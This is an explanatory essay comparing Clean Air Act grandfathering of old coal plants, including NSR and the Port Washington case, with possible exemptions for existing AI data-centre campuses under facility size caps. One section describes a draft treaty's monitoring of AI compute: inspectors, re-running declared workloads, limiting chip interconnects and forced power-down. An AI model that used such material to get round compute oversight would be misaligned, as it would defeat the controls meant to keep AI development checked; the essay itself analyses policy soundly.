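# Grandfathering in environmental law as a precedent for exempting existing AI campuses

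## What would it mean to exempt existing AI campuses from a size limit?

Grandfathering means exempting things that already exist from a new rule. For example, a city grandfathers older houses when it applies a stricter building code only to houses built afterwards. The United States did this nationally in the Clean Air Act, which from 1970 held new power plants to strict emission standards but exempted most existing plants because legislators expected them to retire soon.

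Any government that limited the size of AI data centres would face the same choice about sites already over the limit. An AI campus is a site of one or more data-centre buildings that house AI chips and share power and network links. A facility cap is a legal maximum on the size of one campus, and an above-cap campus is one that already exceeds the cap on the day the cap takes effect. The government could order the owner of an above-cap campus to shrink it to the cap, let it keep operating under conditions, or leave it alone, which is grandfathering in the full sense.

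Owners would probably ask for an exemption as soon as anyone drafted a cap, because so much money is at stake. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) of computing hardware costs about $38 billion to put in place, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, the largest campus now running cost about $47 billion.

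### How large the largest campuses are

Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee, as the world's largest, at about 946 MW. The 6 November edition of its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed a campus at New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, ahead of Colossus 2, at about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's newest figures put Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

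| Campus | Owner | Power capacity of computing hardware (MW) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so the last column gives the number of H100s that would match each campus.

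These numbers go out of date quickly. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which adds that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. No site would have exceeded a cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of March 2026, when the largest had about 490,000. All five campuses in the table now exceed it. Owners plan to expand much further. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028 and New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW the same year. If a cap took effect in 2027, several of these projects would be half built, so the number of campuses above the cap would depend heavily on the date as well as the limit.

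### Megawatts, chips or computing capacity

Which campuses exceed the limit would also depend on its unit. If the limit were 900 MW, New Carlisle would exceed it and Stargate Abilene would not. If it were 900,000 H100-equivalents, the reverse would be true, because Abilene gets about 1,240 H100-equivalents out of each megawatt and New Carlisle only about 790.

An advantage of setting the limit in megawatts is that outsiders can roughly check compliance. A large campus needs a substation and rows of cooling units, and Epoch AI can estimate its power from the number and size of the fans. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and a regulator with a right to inspect the site would do better. But legislators would still have to specify whether the limit covers only computing hardware or the whole campus, and whether it applies to capacity or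 average consumption. The figures in the table count only the computing hardware. To include cooling and other overheads, Epoch by default multiplies by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. Two campuses with 800 MW of servers each could therefore have total capacities of 960 MW and 1,120 MW, on either side of a 1,000 MW cap. Both would comply if the cap applied to average consumption, which is typically 60–80% of capacity.

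The more basic problem with megawatts is that they measure a campus's power use rather than its computing capacity. An owner who replaced old chips with more efficient ones could greatly increase that capacity without drawing more power.

A cap on the number of chips has a related weakness, because a newer chip does more work than an older one but counts the same. Chips can also be hard to count. One of Nvidia's standard server racks holds 72 processors, which are packaged in pairs and sold as 36 "superchips", so Epoch has to cross-check whether a trade report's figure refers to processors or superchips. One advantage of a chip cap is that the hardware itself might enforce it. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, describes chips that can connect only to other chips on an approved list, so that nobody could wire together a cluster above a given size.

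Computing capacity is closest to what worries people who propose limits, because it determines how fast a site can train a model. It is also the hardest of the three to observe. Epoch has to infer which chips most sites contain from the campus's power and what the owner was buying about three months earlier. A cap in H100-equivalents would require an inventory of the chips and a legal rule for converting them into that unit. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, whereas the draft treaty described below defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, at 989 trillion operations per second.

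Applying a size limit also requires deciding where a campus ends. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are within about 10 km of each other, whether or not a network connects them. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill, would treat adjacent "or otherwise connected" sites under common control as one data centre. An owner close to the limit has good reason to prefer a definition that counts one large campus as two small ones.

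### What laws and proposals do about sites already built

No law or treaty in force appears to cap the size of an AI facility, though some bills use size thresholds for other purposes. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a 2026 Senate bill, S.5054, that would require data centres of 25 MW or more to report their electricity and water use. New facilities would file estimates 180 days before opening, and existing ones would have 180 days from enactment to file, so existing sites would get a different timetable but no exemption.

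Proposals to slow AI down mostly aim at construction. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on the blog Continuations, suggests that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build, because the next stage of the race depends on massive additions of capacity. A limit on additions would not cover existing data centres, so it would in effect grandfather them. Sanders's bill and its House version, Ocasio-Cortez's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), go further by halting upgrades to existing AI data centres as well as new construction, though they would let existing sites keep running as they are.

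*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, opposes a ban on new American data centres partly because developers could still build dangerous systems in existing ones or in other countries. This objection seems right. If the danger lies in what a very large campus can do, then the campuses already above the cap are the dangerous ones, and exempting them leaves that danger in place. A cap with an exemption could still slow the growth of the danger. Whether that is worth having depends on whether today's campuses are already large enough to do the harm, and people who favour limits disagree about that.

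By contrast, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a limit on AI models instead of buildings. The draft treaty would prohibit developing, possessing or using any model that took more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train, with no exemption for existing models. Its requirements for hardware are much lighter. Governments would report where their large concentrations of chips are and submit to checks that nobody uses them to break the limit.

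### Permission on condition of monitoring

The fullest treatment of existing sites is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. They say the political will for this does not yet exist.

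The draft limits the size of unmonitored clusters but sets no maximum size for declared facilities. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, or roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026. Colossus 2 is some 92,000 times larger. Any cluster above the limit must sit in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition's technical body. A large data centre may stay where it is, in private hands, but smaller clusters may have to move into a larger site, with their owners using them remotely. Unlike a facility cap, the draft can also favour larger sites. The technical body can require a country to gather its chips into fewer places, because a few big sites are easier to monitor and disable than many small ones.

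The owner of a large campus would give up control over its use. Governments would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find and register every cluster above the threshold, and would update the register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged version that would start with the largest sites and allow only ten days for those above 100,000 H100-equivalents. Owners would need approval to move chips and could not destroy them without oversight. Inspectors would have continuous access. They could use cameras, power measurements and declarations of what the chips are running, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. The technical body could limit the speed of the links between chips, since training a model takes much faster links than running a finished one. If it concluded that it could not verify what a site was doing, the site would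 have to power down, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

The draft's underlying limits apply to training. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why they can tolerate unmonitored clusters of that size. On the same assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed), and if the work divided perfectly across the site, Colossus 2 would take about eleven minutes, so the draft allows a campus of that size only while it is monitored.

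Permission under the MIRI draft is therefore conditional, and it does not depend on a campus's age. A site that opens after the treaty takes effect gets the same treatment as Colossus 2, and Colossus 2 loses its permission the day verification fails. An unconditional exemption from a facility cap would instead depend on whether the campus existed on a certain date, and the owner could then train whatever the law otherwise allowed.

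Scher and colleagues considered harsher terms. They cite arms treaties that set limits below existing levels and made the parties get rid of the excess, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships to be scrapped. They also concede that if the chips survive, a government that broke out of the treaty could start training at once. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to let the chips run so that people could go on using today's AI systems, and they say they tried to balance the benefits and drawbacks but may not have found the best balance.

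Exempting existing campuses would rely on verification, which is risky. By the estimate they adopt, remote monitoring through the chips themselves is two to five years away, so verification would depend on on-site inspectors in the early years. They also judged, as of August 2025, that running existing models was unlikely to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so they concentrated on training. They warn that monitoring becomes harder the longer capabilities advance before a treaty, and might become impossible.

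The draft grandfathers only existing models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people using these, so the draft allows it. But it treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as a modification and limits it to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what a new model may use, so the owner may do little to improve it. Congress tried something similar with power plants, where a big enough change to an old plant was supposed to bring it under the rules for new ones.

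The draft has no such provision for campuses and hardly needs one, because monitoring would continue however often the owner replaced the chips. The coalition could separately limit how many new chips the world makes each year, leaving room for replacements and modest expansion. A facility cap that simply exempted existing campuses would include neither the monitoring nor the production limit. The exemption would be temporary only if above-cap campuses aged and closed by themselves, as Congress relied on old power plants to do in 1970.

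## What did the Clean Air Act exempt, and why?

The Clean Air Act exempted old power plants from national emission limits and left their regulation to the states, which had to clean up their air but could choose how. People still disagree about whether Congress meant to favour old plants or simply expected the states to deal with them.

### Air-quality standards, state plans and limits for new plants

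Congress passed the first Clean Air Act in 1963 and rewrote it in 1970. *Modernizing the Clean Air Act* (Nordhaus, 2012) sets out the steps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets standards for how much of each common pollutant, such as sulphur dioxide, the outdoor air may contain, at levels that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Each state then writes a plan for meeting these standards, which must list the sources of the pollutant, set limits for them and show by modelling that the limits are enough. If a state fails to submit an adequate plan, EPA must write one for it.

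The Act added national limits for new plants, called the New Source Performance Standards (NSPS). EPA bases these on the best proven method of cutting emissions, taking cost into account, and they apply regardless of local air quality. The first standards for power plants covered plants whose construction began after August 1971. A coal boiler larger than 73 MW could emit at most 1.2 lb of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from its fuel. Its owner could comply by burning low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust.

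An older plant had no national limit for sulphur dioxide unless its owner modified it, which the Act defines as making a physical or operational change that increases emissions. State plans, however, could limit emissions from a plant of any age. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, whose book *Struggling for Air* is the best-known attack on the exemption, write in Power Magazine's *Learning from the Clean Air Act's Tragic Flaw* that existing plants could go on polluting "in unlimited amounts", which is true only of the national standards. Ohio, Indiana and Missouri all wrote ambitious plans that covered existing coal plants, according to the law professor Craig Oren's *Struggling for Context* (2016). For plants near the Kentucky border, Indiana chose 1.2 lb per million Btu, the same limit EPA had set for new plants.

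In 1977 Congress kept the distinction between old and new plants and added a permit programme, New Source Review (NSR). An owner needed a permit before building a large new plant or making a major modification to an old one. Where the air met the national standards, the owner had to install the best available control technology. Where it did not, the owner had to match the lowest emission rate that any similar plant had achieved or any state plan required, and offset the new emissions with cuts elsewhere. An owner did not need this permit to keep running an old plant unchanged.

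Congress also told EPA to change the NSPS so that every new plant removed a percentage of its sulphur dioxide, whatever coal it burned. EPA's revised standard applied to plants begun after September 1978. It kept the 1.2 lb limit and required the owner to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide that the fuel would otherwise give off, or 70% for the cleanest coal. A plant whose coal would give off 1.1 lb per million Btu untreated needed no control equipment under the 1971 standard but needed a scrubber under the 1978 one. According to Oren, this requirement began in the House of Representatives as a concession to producers of high-sulphur coal, who feared that new plants would otherwise buy low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists supported it too.

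| Construction began | National sulphur dioxide standard for large coal boilers | How an owner could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 1971 | None, unless the owner modified the plant | No national requirement; state limits only |
| August 1971 to September 1978 | 1.2 lb per million Btu | Low-sulphur coal or a scrubber |
| After September 1978 | 1.2 lb per million Btu, and removal of 70–90% | A scrubber, whatever the coal |

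Biewald, White and colleagues (1998) estimated in *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability*, a report for state utility regulators, that older plants could therefore emit two to six times as much sulphur dioxide as new ones.

### What an exempt owner avoided

EPA estimated in 2003 that a scrubber for a 100 MW boiler would cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2.0 million a year to run. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites these figures and adds that a scrubber raises the fuel needed for each unit of electricity by about 2% and that its chemicals make maintenance expensive. Over 30 years, the running costs would total $24 million to $60 million before discounting.

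The estimate for installing scrubbers ranges from $250 to $1,500 per kilowatt. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represents coal plant owners, said in Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues' *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a published panel discussion, that scrubbers for a 600 MW plant cost about $500 million. That is roughly $830 per kilowatt, near the middle of the range.

The owner of an exempt plant also avoided the permit process, which took an average of 496 days for a new coal boiler between 2002 and 2014, according to Bialek and colleagues. In areas that failed the air-quality standards, the owner of a new plant might also have to buy offsets, which cost $6,000 to $7,667 per ton of annual sulphur dioxide emissions in 2001.

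These costs do not show how much Congress thought the exemption was worth in 1970. The industry then considered scrubbers infeasible, and for most of the 1970s the owner of a new plant could use low-sulphur coal instead. The exemption became much more valuable in 1978, when owners of new plants lost that option. From then on, replacing an old coal plant with a new one meant paying for a scrubber, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants open.

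### How long Congress expected old plants to last

The usual account, which Bialek and colleagues give, is that Congress expected existing plants to close at the end of their ordinary economic lives, then about 30 years. As evidence, they cite a remark by Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee that is quoted in Revesz and Lienke's book. Baker told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years". By that forecast, a 20-year-old plant would close when it was between 25 and 40 years old, which is consistent with a 30-year life but also with a considerably longer one.

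Biewald and colleagues found it "surprisingly difficult" to establish what Congress and EPA had assumed, because the legislation contains little on the subject, so they relied partly on interviews. Thomas Jorling, who had been counsel to the Republican minority on the Senate committee that drafted the 1970 Act, told them it was implicit that old plants would be replaced within their normal operating lifetimes. David Hawkins, an environmental lawyer who helped to shape the 1977 amendments, agreed that people had assumed old plants would eventually be replaced. Both men were recalling events from roughly two decades earlier or more, but they had worked on different versions of the law and gave the same answer.

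Neither of them is reported to have named a number of years. In 1982 the Congressional Budget Office put the operating life of most electric plants at "usually 50 years", well above 30, and expected most existing sources to run through 2010, with emissions falling sharply only after that. This estimate came five years after Congress had renewed the exemption, so it does not prove what legislators believed when they voted, but it suggests that the 30-year life was a looser assumption than later accounts imply. I think there is good evidence that Congress expected old plants to retire, but only weak evidence that it was counting on any particular date.

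Coal plants were also expected to close for reasons other than age. Oren points out that coal had been losing markets since the Second World War and that some utilities, such as Consolidated Edison in New York, had already switched to oil, mainly because it was cheaper. Others planned to replace coal plants with nuclear ones. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 led Congress to push oil-burning plants towards coal, and the growth of nuclear power stopped amid the controversies of the 1970s, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In 1979 EPA still assumed that nuclear capacity would more than double between 1985 and 1995. The forecast behind the exemption therefore depended partly on fuel markets, and it would probably have been wrong to some extent even if Congress had treated all plants alike.

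### Why Congress treated old plants differently

Cost is the explanation with the clearest support in the record. In its 1970 report, the Senate committee called for "maximum feasible control of new sources at the time of their construction" as the most effective approach. An engineer designing a new plant can choose the site and leave room for a scrubber, while the owner of an old plant may have to rebuild part of it. A new plant also has decades to recover the expense. EPA (2015) used this argument in a legal memorandum defending a requirement for partial carbon capture at new coal plants.

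Revesz and Lienke accept that retrofitting usually costs more, but they argue in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* that the saving from exempting an old plant shrinks as its equipment wears out and pollution controls become cheaper. This seems right, so the cost of retrofitting is a better argument for giving old plants a weaker standard or a delay than for exempting them permanently.

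Revesz and Lienke also discuss fairness to owners who had relied on earlier rules. The argument is that someone who built a plant lawfully should not lose money because Congress later changed the law. They answer that investors know laws change and that nobody compensates them when demand falls. They attribute the fairness argument to legal scholarship, not to legislators in 1970.

Their third explanation is political. An exemption wins the support of existing companies, or at least weakens their opposition, and can divide an industry. Companies that have finished growing may welcome strict rules for new plants because the rules keep out competitors. Bumpers thinks Congress had little choice. He told the panel with Revesz and colleagues that the alternative in 1970 was to make every major source in the country, including many that were not causing violations of the air-quality standards,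 install controls quickly at a cost of billions or even trillions of dollars.

Revesz and Lienke argue that Congress could have taken a middle course on air pollution, as it did for water in the Clean Water Act of 1972. That act gave existing factories five years to meet a fairly lax national standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. Alternatively, they argue, Congress could have exempted each power plant only until it was thirty years old.

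Oren replies that the comparison with water is misleading because two things were true of water by 1972 but not of air. The federal government already ran a permit programme for existing water polluters, following two Supreme Court decisions, and regulators had tried and failed to set limits on individual polluters by working back from water quality.

His larger objection is that Revesz and Lienke misread why the exemption arose. In 1967 the Johnson administration proposed national emission standards for both new and existing plants. Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee on air pollution, opposed them. He argued that pollution varied from place to place, so a uniform limit would often be too weak to make the air healthy. The 1970 Act followed his approach and required polluters to do whatever was needed to make the air healthy. The committee wrote that existing sources should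 "meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

On this account, the national limits on new plants need explaining, and Oren attributes them to what he calls site-shifting. If limits depended only on local air quality, companies would build in places with clean air, where the rules would be looser, and cities with dirty air would resist strict plans for fear of losing jobs. Nixon administration officials gave Congress this reason for a national standard. The reason did not apply to existing plants, whose owners had already chosen a site. Lienke reports a similar account from Leon Billings, Muskie's longtime chief of staff, who said Congress had not seen itself as giving old plants a pass because it thought the air-quality standards would cover them.

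Oren's account explains the design of the 1970 Act better than a simple political bargain does, but Oren also sees a role for politics. The chairmen of the full committees in both houses came from West Virginia, a coal state, and he finds it hard to imagine the Senate chairman accepting national controls on existing coal plants.

His defence is also much stronger for 1970 than for 1977. He argues that Muskie could not have foreseen the scrubber requirement, and that scientists did not yet understand how far sulphur dioxide travelled or how much harm fine particles did. But Congress itself wrote the scrubber requirement in the 1977 amendments, and by then the oil embargo had already upset the plans to move away from coal. Congress also knew that state plans had problems, because it tried in the same amendments to restrict tall smokestacks, which owners had built to spread pollution over a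 wider area instead of reducing it.

### Would national limits on old plants have worked?

Oren doubts that standards for existing plants would have done as much good as Revesz and Lienke assume, because utilities would have used their influence to weaken or delay them. His example is the Clean Water Act's rule on power plants' cooling water intakes, which kill fish and other organisms. Congress ordered EPA in 1972 to require the best available technology. EPA did not issue the standards for existing plants until 2004, and it weighed costs against benefits in setting them.

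Revesz and Lienke draw the opposite lesson from the same statute, crediting its limits on existing factories with eliminating the vast majority of water pollution from pipes and other identifiable outlets. Their example is more like a limit on smokestack emissions, while Oren's involves the same industry and lobbyists. Together, the examples suggest that national limits would have helped, but later and less than one would expect from reading a statute.

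But the same pressures weakened the state plans. Lienke describes states that set strict limits for old plants but did not enforce them, and courts that replaced missed deadlines with later ones. Tall stacks let a plant meet the standard near its own site while its pollution drifted into other states. If lobbying would have weakened a national limit, Congress seems to have had little reason to expect fifty separate state plans to do better.

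### Did Congress mean old plants to retrofit eventually?

Rivkin, Casey and DeLaquil (2006), lawyers on the industry side, reject the idea that old plants ever had a grace period. Their Federalist Society paper, *EPA's NSR Enforcement Policy*, opposes a series of lawsuits in which EPA accused utilities of modifying old plants without permits. The paper argues that Congress created NSR to manage the growth in emissions that comes with economic development. In the lawyers' view, an owner had to install controls when building a plant, or when changing an old one so much that it became equivalent to a new one. The states and other parts of the Act were responsible for cutting pollution from unchanged plants.

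The law's text supports them on the narrow point. Neither the 1970 Act nor the 1977 amendments set an expiry date for the exemption or required plants to install controls at a certain age. Even the expectation of early retirement fits their reading, since legislators who thought a plant would soon close had little reason to plan for its retrofit. The committee's threat to close plants is weak evidence for the other side, because it concerned the air-quality standards and came seven years before NSR existed.

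Baker, Jorling and Hawkins all describe an expectation that old plants would close. Congress also applied the new-plant rules to modified plants, so it must have expected some old ones to install controls. The record therefore does not support the conclusion that Congress was content for old plants to run indefinitely without modern controls. But because Congress wrote no end date into the law, only modification could bring an old plant under the NSPS or NSR, and a great deal of money came to depend on how much an owner could repair before the work counted as a modification.

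## When did work on an old plant make it count as new?

An old plant lost its exemption when its owner modified it. In the 1970 Act, Congress defined a modification as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of," a source, if the change increases the amount of any pollutant the source emits or adds a new one. In 1977 Congress applied the same definition to NSR. It did not specify how large a change had to be or how to measure an increase, so EPA and the courts had to decide both.

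Taken literally, the definition covers very small jobs. Cudahy (1990) pointed out in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* that replacing leaky pipes could count as a modification if the plant then emitted more. EPA therefore wrote exceptions, including one for longer operating hours and one for maintenance, repair and replacement that it considered routine for that type of plant. The second, called the routine maintenance exclusion, mattered a great deal because power plants need constant repair and the regulations did not define "routine".

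### What counted as routine at Port Washington

The leading case concerned a coal plant at Port Washington, on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee. Wisconsin Electric Power Company had opened its five 80 MW units between 1935 and 1950. By the mid-1980s four of them had cracks in their rear steam drums, the steel cylinders that separate steam from water in a boiler. The company had shut down unit 5 because its drum might burst, and the plant could produce only 240 MW of its original 400 MW.

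The company had planned to retire two units in 1992 and the other three in 1999. It had intended to scrap the plant and build a new one, according to Parker (1992), a lawyer writing in the Environmental Law Reporter. But in 1987 the company asked state regulators to approve a renovation that would keep all five units running at full capacity until 2010, when the oldest would be 75 years old.

The original retirement dates imply working lives of 49 to 57 years. The company acknowledged in court that about 50 years was normal for these units, which matches the Congressional Budget Office's 1982 estimate.

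The company proposed to replace the steam drums on units 2 to 5. Each drum was 60 feet long, with walls more than five inches thick. The company would also replace the air heaters, which warm the air before combustion, on units 1 to 4, and repair turbines and other equipment. The work would take four years and put each unit out of service for nine months.

State officials asked EPA whether the company needed a permit. EPA's acting head of air policy explained in a memorandum, *Physical Change at a Major Stationary Source* (Clay, 1988), that EPA decides case by case whether work is routine, weighing five main factors to reach a "common-sense finding".

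| Factor | Port Washington |
|---|---|
| Nature | Replacement of major components that the plant could not run without |
| Extent | Work on all five units, with nine-month shutdowns |
| Purpose | To restore lost capacity and run until 2010 instead of retiring |
| Frequency | Once or twice in a unit's life; the company had never replaced a steam drum at any of its coal plants |
| Cost | $87.5 million, or about 15% of the cost of a new plant on an annualised basis |

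The court used a lower cost of at least $70.5 million, which left out about $17 million of exhaust-treatment equipment and related work that the company had added to the project.

All five factors supported the same conclusion, so Port Washington was an easy case and offers little guidance on harder ones. Clay gave the factors no weights or thresholds, and warned that the decision would not necessarily determine the outcome for other projects. An owner who wanted to replace one large boiler part that other utilities replaced every fifteen years could not tell from the memorandum what EPA would decide.

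Judging a project by its purpose also gave owners a reason to describe their work carefully. Wisconsin Electric had called its project "life extension" and told state regulators that its application left out repetitive maintenance, and EPA used both statements against it. *Air Quality and Electricity* (Parker and Blodgett 2000), a report for Congress, quotes a 1989 trade magazine's observation that many utilities would avoid the term "life extension" because modified plants could lose their exemption.

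The company challenged EPA in the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin. It argued first that replacing a worn part with a similar new one is not a change, because the plant runs as it did before the part wore out. Cudahy, writing for the court, rejected this because Congress had written "any physical change". He added that the company's reading would let owners replace major systems and postpone the new-plant rules indefinitely, and he saw no reason to think Congress had intended that. His ruling is hard to reconcile with the view of Rivkin and his co-authors that an old plant needed modern controls only once changes had made it equivalent to a new one.

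The company also argued that the work was routine even if it was a change. It listed forty air heaters that other owners had replaced without losing their exemptions. EPA answered that those heaters were of different types, at least one of which allows an owner to replace the worn surfaces without removing the whole unit. Port Washington's heaters had to be removed whole, and the court accepted this distinction.

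The company also objected that every repair prolongs a plant's life, so EPA could not treat life extension as a sign that work was unusual. Cudahy replied that the planned retirement dates must already have allowed for ordinary repairs, and that this project went further by moving those dates. This is a good answer when an owner has written down a retirement date, but it would be much harder to use against an owner who never set one.

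Courts at the time gave agencies wide latitude to interpret their own regulations, so the court did not define routine work itself. It asked only whether EPA's finding was reasonable, and held that it was.

### The 50% rule for rebuilt plants

Wisconsin Electric also argued that EPA already had a separate rule for extensive replacements. Under this "reconstruction" rule, an old unit becomes subject to the NSPS if the capital cost of its new components exceeds 50% of that of a comparable new unit, whether or not its emissions rise. None of the Port Washington units appeared to reach 50%, and the company put the cost of the air heaters at less than 6%. It concluded that EPA could not count cost or extent against a project below that threshold.

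Cudahy disagreed because the two rules have different aims. EPA wrote the reconstruction rule to discourage owners from keeping an old unit running that they would otherwise replace. The modification rule covers cheaper work, but only if emissions increase. Suppose a new unit would cost $200 million. Spending $110 million on components for an old one would be reconstruction even if its emissions fell. Spending $90 million would not be reconstruction, but it could be a modification if emissions rose.

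The 50% rule is much easier to apply than the five factors, but it covers far fewer projects. Wisconsin Electric expected to add roughly 20 years to its plant's life without reaching the threshold. The rule also applies only to the NSPS. EPA decided in 1980 that it was unnecessary for NSR. An owner who rebuilt most of a unit without increasing its emissions therefore had to meet the NSPS but did not need an NSR permit.

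### Emissions per hour and emissions per year

Even a change that was not routine ended a plant's exemption only if emissions increased, and EPA measures the increase differently under its two programmes. For the NSPS, it compares a unit's maximum possible hourly emissions just before the work and after it. For NSR, it compares tons per year, which depend on how many hours the unit runs, and ignores increases below a "significant" threshold of 40 tons a year each for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

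Suppose a unit emits 1,000 lb of sulphur dioxide an hour and runs for 5,000 hours a year because its boiler often breaks down. It emits 2,500 short tons (of 2,000 lb each) a year. After repairs it runs for 7,000 hours and emits 3,500 tons. The hourly rate is still 1,000 lb, so the repairs are not a modification under the NSPS. Annual emissions have risen by 1,000 tons, 25 times the threshold, so the repairs are a modification under NSR unless they are routine.

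At 1,000 lb an hour, 80 extra hours a year would reach the threshold. The owner could avoid the permit by accepting a legally binding limit and adding equipment that cut the hourly rate to 725 lb, which would keep the annual increase just under 40 tons.

The reason for the increase in hours also matters. If demand for electricity grew and the owner ran an unrepaired unit for 7,000 hours, it would emit the same extra 1,000 tons, but the owner would need no permit. EPA allowed this because requiring a permit for longer hours would stop companies from responding to the market. Wisconsin Electric claimed this exception, but EPA refused and the court agreed, because the company's plans to run the plant harder depended on the renovation.

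The hourly test compares emissions with the unit's condition immediately before the work, not its original design capacity, so restoring lost capacity counts as an increase. After Clay's memorandum, Wisconsin Electric ran new tests showing that units 2 and 3 could still reach 80 MW. EPA accepted that their hourly emissions would not rise and stopped applying the NSPS to them, although the company planned to replace the steam drums and air heaters on both. Unit 5 was idle, so its baseline was zero and any restart would count as an increase. The company asked EPA to use a more representative earlier year, but the court held that the regulations did not require it. An owner who repaired a unit before it lost capacity would therefore be less likely to trigger the NSPS than one who waited.

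EPA gave credit for pollution-control equipment but would not let the company offset an increase in hourly emissions by burning low-sulphur coal, because an owner could later switch back without triggering the rule. The court upheld this distinction too, citing the 1977 scrubber requirement.

### How the baseline and the forecast changed the answer

The annual test requires a baseline for past emissions and an estimate of future ones. Under the rules at the time, the baseline was the plant's average emissions over two years of normal operation before the change, though EPA could choose different years if they were more representative. To estimate future emissions, EPA initially used Port Washington's "potential to emit", which assumed the plant would run for all 8,760 hours of the year.

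These choices can matter more than the work itself. For the example unit, which emits 1,000 lb an hour, the calculated increase could range from zero to 1,880 tons.

| Baseline | Increase if EPA forecasts 7,000 hours | Increase if EPA assumes 8,760 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours (2,500 tons) | 1,000 tons | 1,880 tons |
| 7,000 hours (3,500 tons) | None | 880 tons |

Coal units do not run all year without stopping, so if EPA assumes that a unit will run continuously after a non-routine change, almost any such change will appear to increase emissions. The Seventh Circuit rejected this assumption for the Port Washington plant. EPA's regulations allowed it for units that had not "begun normal operations", and EPA claimed that this included modified units. Judge Cudahy found the reasoning circular, because EPA was assuming that the units were modified in order to prove it. He also held that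 EPA could not rely on the company's forecast unless it was legally enforceable. The court upheld EPA on the New Source Performance Standards but told it to reconsider whether the company needed a New Source Review permit.

In its new decision, EPA used 1983 and 1984 as the baseline. The company had not yet found the cracks in those years, and the plant ran at about 29% of capacity. EPA estimated that the renovated plant would run at 42%, as it had in 1978 and 1979. The company wanted EPA to assume that the plant would keep running its present hours. EPA replied that this method would never show an increase after a like-for-like replacement, and that the company itself had forecast 42% to state officials.

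| Pollutant | 1983–84 average (tons a year) | Estimate after renovation (tons a year) | Threshold for an increase (tons a year) | NSR permit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 24,236 | 15,919 | 40 | No |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2,592 | 3,405 | 40 | Yes |
| Particulate matter | 328 | 323 | 25 | No |
| Carbon monoxide | 144 | 217 | 100 | No |
| Hydrocarbons | 17 | 25 | 40 | No |

The company therefore needed a permit for nitrogen oxides but not for sulphur dioxide. It planned to burn coal with less sulphur and to install sulphur controls on three units, and EPA counted both measures provided they became legally binding. Low-sulphur coal thus helped the company under the annual test but could not help under the hourly one.

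Different baseline years would probably have reversed both results. In 1988 and 1989 the plant ran at less than 10% of capacity. At that level, and at the hourly rates of 1983–84, it would have emitted no more than about 9,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, so 15,919 tons would have been a large increase. With a 1978–79 baseline, the increase in nitrogen oxides would probably have disappeared, because the estimate of future emissions assumed the plant would burn as much fuel as it had in those years.

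EPA applied the court's ruling only to like-for-like replacements and said it would keep using potential emissions for other non-routine changes. It changed its approach in 1992. According to Parker and Blodgett, the test has since compared actual emissions before the work with projected actual emissions afterwards.

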